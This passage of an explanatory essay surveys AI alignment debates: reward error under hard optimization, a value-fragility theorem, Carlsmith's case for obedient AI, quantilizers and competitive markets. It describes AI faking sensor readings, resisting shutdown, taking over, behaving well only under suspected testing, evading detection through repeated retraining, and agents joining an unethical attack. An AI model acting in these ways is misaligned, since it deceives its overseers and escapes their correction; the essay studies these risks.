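U(s) ≥ U′(s) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε, however hard the AI searches.

Jenner and Treutlein expect trained systems to have a different kind of error, one that is almost absent in ordinary situations but enormous in a few. For example, an AI might take control of the cameras and sensors that people rely on, so that everything looked fine when it wasn't. A reward based on what people see would be highest for this outcome. They also think the comparison with faces supports their view. Image generators produce typical faces, but if a program searches for the picture that a face detector rates most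 highly, the result doesn't look like a face at all.

Jenner and Treutlein seem right about hard search, while Grace's comparison suits systems that mostly imitate people. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a moderate amount of optimization improved quality, but it is unclear whether companies will stop at a moderate amount. Grace expects customers to avoid relentless maximizers, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Jenner and Treutlein answer that nobody has managed to do some jobs, such as preventing all disease, by normal methods, so any system that succeeds must find an unusual one.

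If Grace is right, better training data will make an AI's worst mistakes smaller as well as its typical ones. Her position would be weakened if systems got steadily better on ordinary cases while their rare failures stayed just as bad. If the rare failures shrank too, even under hard search, Jenner and Treutlein would have less reason to worry.

### What can happen in the limit

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which rare errors can be fatal. People value each state of the world x at f(x), and training gives the agent its own value function g, which must pass some test of similarity to f. The agent optimizes the world with power k. At k = 0 it changes nothing. As k rises, the average of g never falls, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest possible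 value. One such optimizer multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k·g(x)), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

Cross and colleagues call g "η-catastrophic" if unlimited optimization brings the average of f down to η or below, regardless of the starting probabilities and the optimizer the agent uses. They call g simply "catastrophic" if η is the lowest value f can take.

They give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. The switches have four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the last, which causes a crash, at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, average human value is 0.5 at k = 0, 0.26 at k = 10 and less than 0.01 at k = 50. An agent with the right values would reach 0.87 at k = 10.

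Suppose the test limits the proportion of states on which f and g differ, and people consider no state perfect. A catastrophic g can then pass unless the test allows no errors. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a wrong value for just one of them can make g catastrophic. The test can be looser if people consider many states perfect, because a catastrophic g would have to be wrong about all of them.

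For a world that varies continuously, such as the positions of atoms in a box, the result is worse. Some catastrophic g will pass the test no matter how closely f and g are required to match, or across how much of the world, short of all of it. Cross and colleagues build such a g by starting with people's own values and adding a very thin spike at the worst possible state, along with some smaller adjustments. Samples will almost always miss the spike, but an unlimited search will find it. Jenner and Treutlein's condition, that the two functions never differ by more than ε, would rule out a tall spike, but testers can't check the condition at every state.

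In the third version, the agent cares about everything people care about but trades them off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, but serve a huge number of meals that nobody enjoys. Some such agent would choose each combination where the restaurant can't improve one without losing some of the other. The worst possible outcome is therefore whichever of these combinations people like least.

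How much damage a given error in the agent's values does depends heavily on the available trade-offs. Suppose there are two goods, a and b, and people's value is 2a + b while the agent's is a + 2b. If the two goods must add up to 1, the agent chooses all b, and people get 1 instead of 2, a loss of half the possible value. If the limit is a² + b² = 1, each additional unit of one good requires giving up more of the other, so the agent chooses a mixture. People then get 1.79 instead of 2.24, a loss of a fifth.

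Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in a weak system can become very large once the system is smarter. The theorems show that this can happen, but not how often it would. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the function with the spike isn't natural, and that they would need to know how training selects value functions to work out the probability. If we assume that training favours simple functions, the probability could be almost anything, depending on how we measure simplicity. Researchers could learn more by training many copies of a system from different random starting points, optimizing hard for what each had learned, and counting how many ended in disaster. A low count would weaken the practical case for fragility, though the theorems would still hold.

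### Following instructions instead

Carlsmith agrees with the pessimists about value fragility in AI systems that optimize extremely hard for long-term goals. He also thinks current methods may well produce AI systems with strange motives. He argues that developers should avoid building agents of that kind and instead build systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or trying to take over.

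An AI like this needs to reject certain actions, much as an honest accountant refuses to embezzle regardless of how she thinks her employer will spend the money. Its reasons for refusing can be unlike a person's, provided it refuses in the dangerous situations it meets. Carlsmith compares this to image-recognition software, which makes odd mistakes on pictures designed to fool it but may still be reliable enough to use.

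Carlsmith wants to avoid AI takeover altogether. Even an AI with exactly the right long-term goals would not meet his standard, because it would have good reason to take over and run things well. He lists four things that determine whether an AI goes rogue: how content it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to the methods, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power. The small model leaves out aversion to the methods, the factor his approach relies on most.

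He also sees an important difference between AI training and evolution. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, but a language model learns what helpfulness and honesty mean from human writing early in training. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but developers can at least target concepts the model already has.

Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI with even a few long-term goals might find a route to power that broke none of the rules it cared about. It might also behave well only because it suspected a test. Its good behaviour has to carry over to the first situation in which it could actually take control, which developers can't safely rehearse. Strange motives make these problems harder because people can't easily predict how such motives will apply in a new case. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on powerful AI systems with alien drives to turn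 down power, and he hopes to use early systems for safety research so that people can move quickly to a better arrangement.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that obedient AI is a better first target than a perfectly benevolent ruler. They expect attempts to build it to fail because they think a mind that pursues a goal relentlessly is simpler and more stable than one that pursues it within limits.

Carlsmith would have less reason for hope if refusals became less reliable as models improved, or as their chances of success became more realistic. The July attack is already some evidence against his view, since the agents took part despite recognising that it was unethical. A long run of good behaviour would support his view, but less than one might expect. Redwood Research imagines an AI called Alex whose developers catch it misbehaving, train the behaviour away and carry on. Each round favours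 a version that is better at avoiding detection, until the developers see no misbehaviour at all.

### Choosing from the top one per cent

Developers could also try to build satisficing into the way a system chooses. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a distribution of fairly safe actions, such as those a competent person might take in the same position. It ranks these actions and picks one at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. Cross and colleagues suggest it as a possible alternative to agents that maximize.

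Sampling from the top fraction q limits the risk because it makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If one in a million ordinary actions would be a disaster and q is 1%, the chance of disaster is at most 1 in 10,000, even if the ranking puts every disaster at the top. A maximizer with the same ranking would choose a disaster if it considered one.

Quantilizing weakens performance. If the quality of ordinary actions follows a bell curve and the ranking is accurate, the top 1% are on average 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical action, while the best of a million would be about 4.9 better. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a cure that every medical researcher has missed, because plans that no competent person would think of hardly appear in the starting distribution. Reducing q improves the results, but halving q doubles the limit on risk.

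Small risks also add up over many decisions. A system that made 10,000 choices a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster, could cause a disaster a day, whereas people making as many choices in the ordinary way would cause one about every hundred days. If useful work turned out to need a very small q, little protection would remain, which would be the clearest sign that the idea had failed.

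A plain satisficer has a different weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a very lazy man who sees a chance to create a tireless servant. His laziness makes him more dangerous, because building the servant is an easy way to get everything done. A quantilizer would rarely build such a servant if the people it imitated rarely did, but it might do so more often if it imitated AI developers, whose job is to build them.

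### Many modest systems in one market

Even if every AI settles for good enough, somebody still chooses which ones to copy. Suppose 1,000 companies each ask a quantilizer for a business plan, with q at 1%, and investors fund the plan with the best results. The winning plan would be about 4.4 standard deviations better than an ordinary one, compared with 2.7 for a single quantilizer's plan. If each plan has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a disaster, the chance that the winner is one could be as high as 1 in 10. The market as a whole searches much more extensively than any single AI, much as food companies search through many recipes for shoppers who look at only a few.

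The risk gets that high only if disastrous plans do well on whatever investors measure. Grace expects buyers to reject systems that cause them trouble, which would push companies towards restraint. But she adds that some of the harm will fall on other people, so the market will probably favour more relentless systems than would be best for society. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that companies won't make lazy AI because it is less profitable.

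Rivalry can also make the task itself harder. Jenner and Treutlein give the example of an election campaign. At first, software that places advertisements well might be enough to win. Once the other party has it too, the campaign needs software that can beat an opponent with the same tools, and each improvement by one side raises what the other needs. A party that held back would lose, just as a platform that limits how long teenagers can use it loses those teenagers to its rivals.

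But several AI systems could keep one another in check. One of Jenner and Treutlein's readers pointed out that 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and that far fewer could do it with modern weapons. Yet soldiers rarely seize their own countries, partly because coup plotters can't be sure of one another's support. Copies of the same AI model may trust one another more easily. The July agents cooperated within hours, but in Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating.

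The same discussion raised a possible slower failure, in which AI systems obey the law and people still own everything on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want. The reader who had brought up the soldiers didn't think this was obviously worse than life today. He said companies sometimes trick him into buying rubbish, but he is still far better off than he would have been in the Stone Age. The reply was that chasing profit and similar proxies may help people up to a point and then start to hurt them, as happened to response quality in the reward model experiments.

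Whether competition favours restraint in AI therefore depends largely on who suffers from an AI's mistakes and how soon. If a household robot breaks the plates, its owner will buy a gentler one next time. But cigarette smoke harmed people who had never bought a packet, and smokers often fell ill only decades later, so competition among tobacco companies did little to protect anyone.
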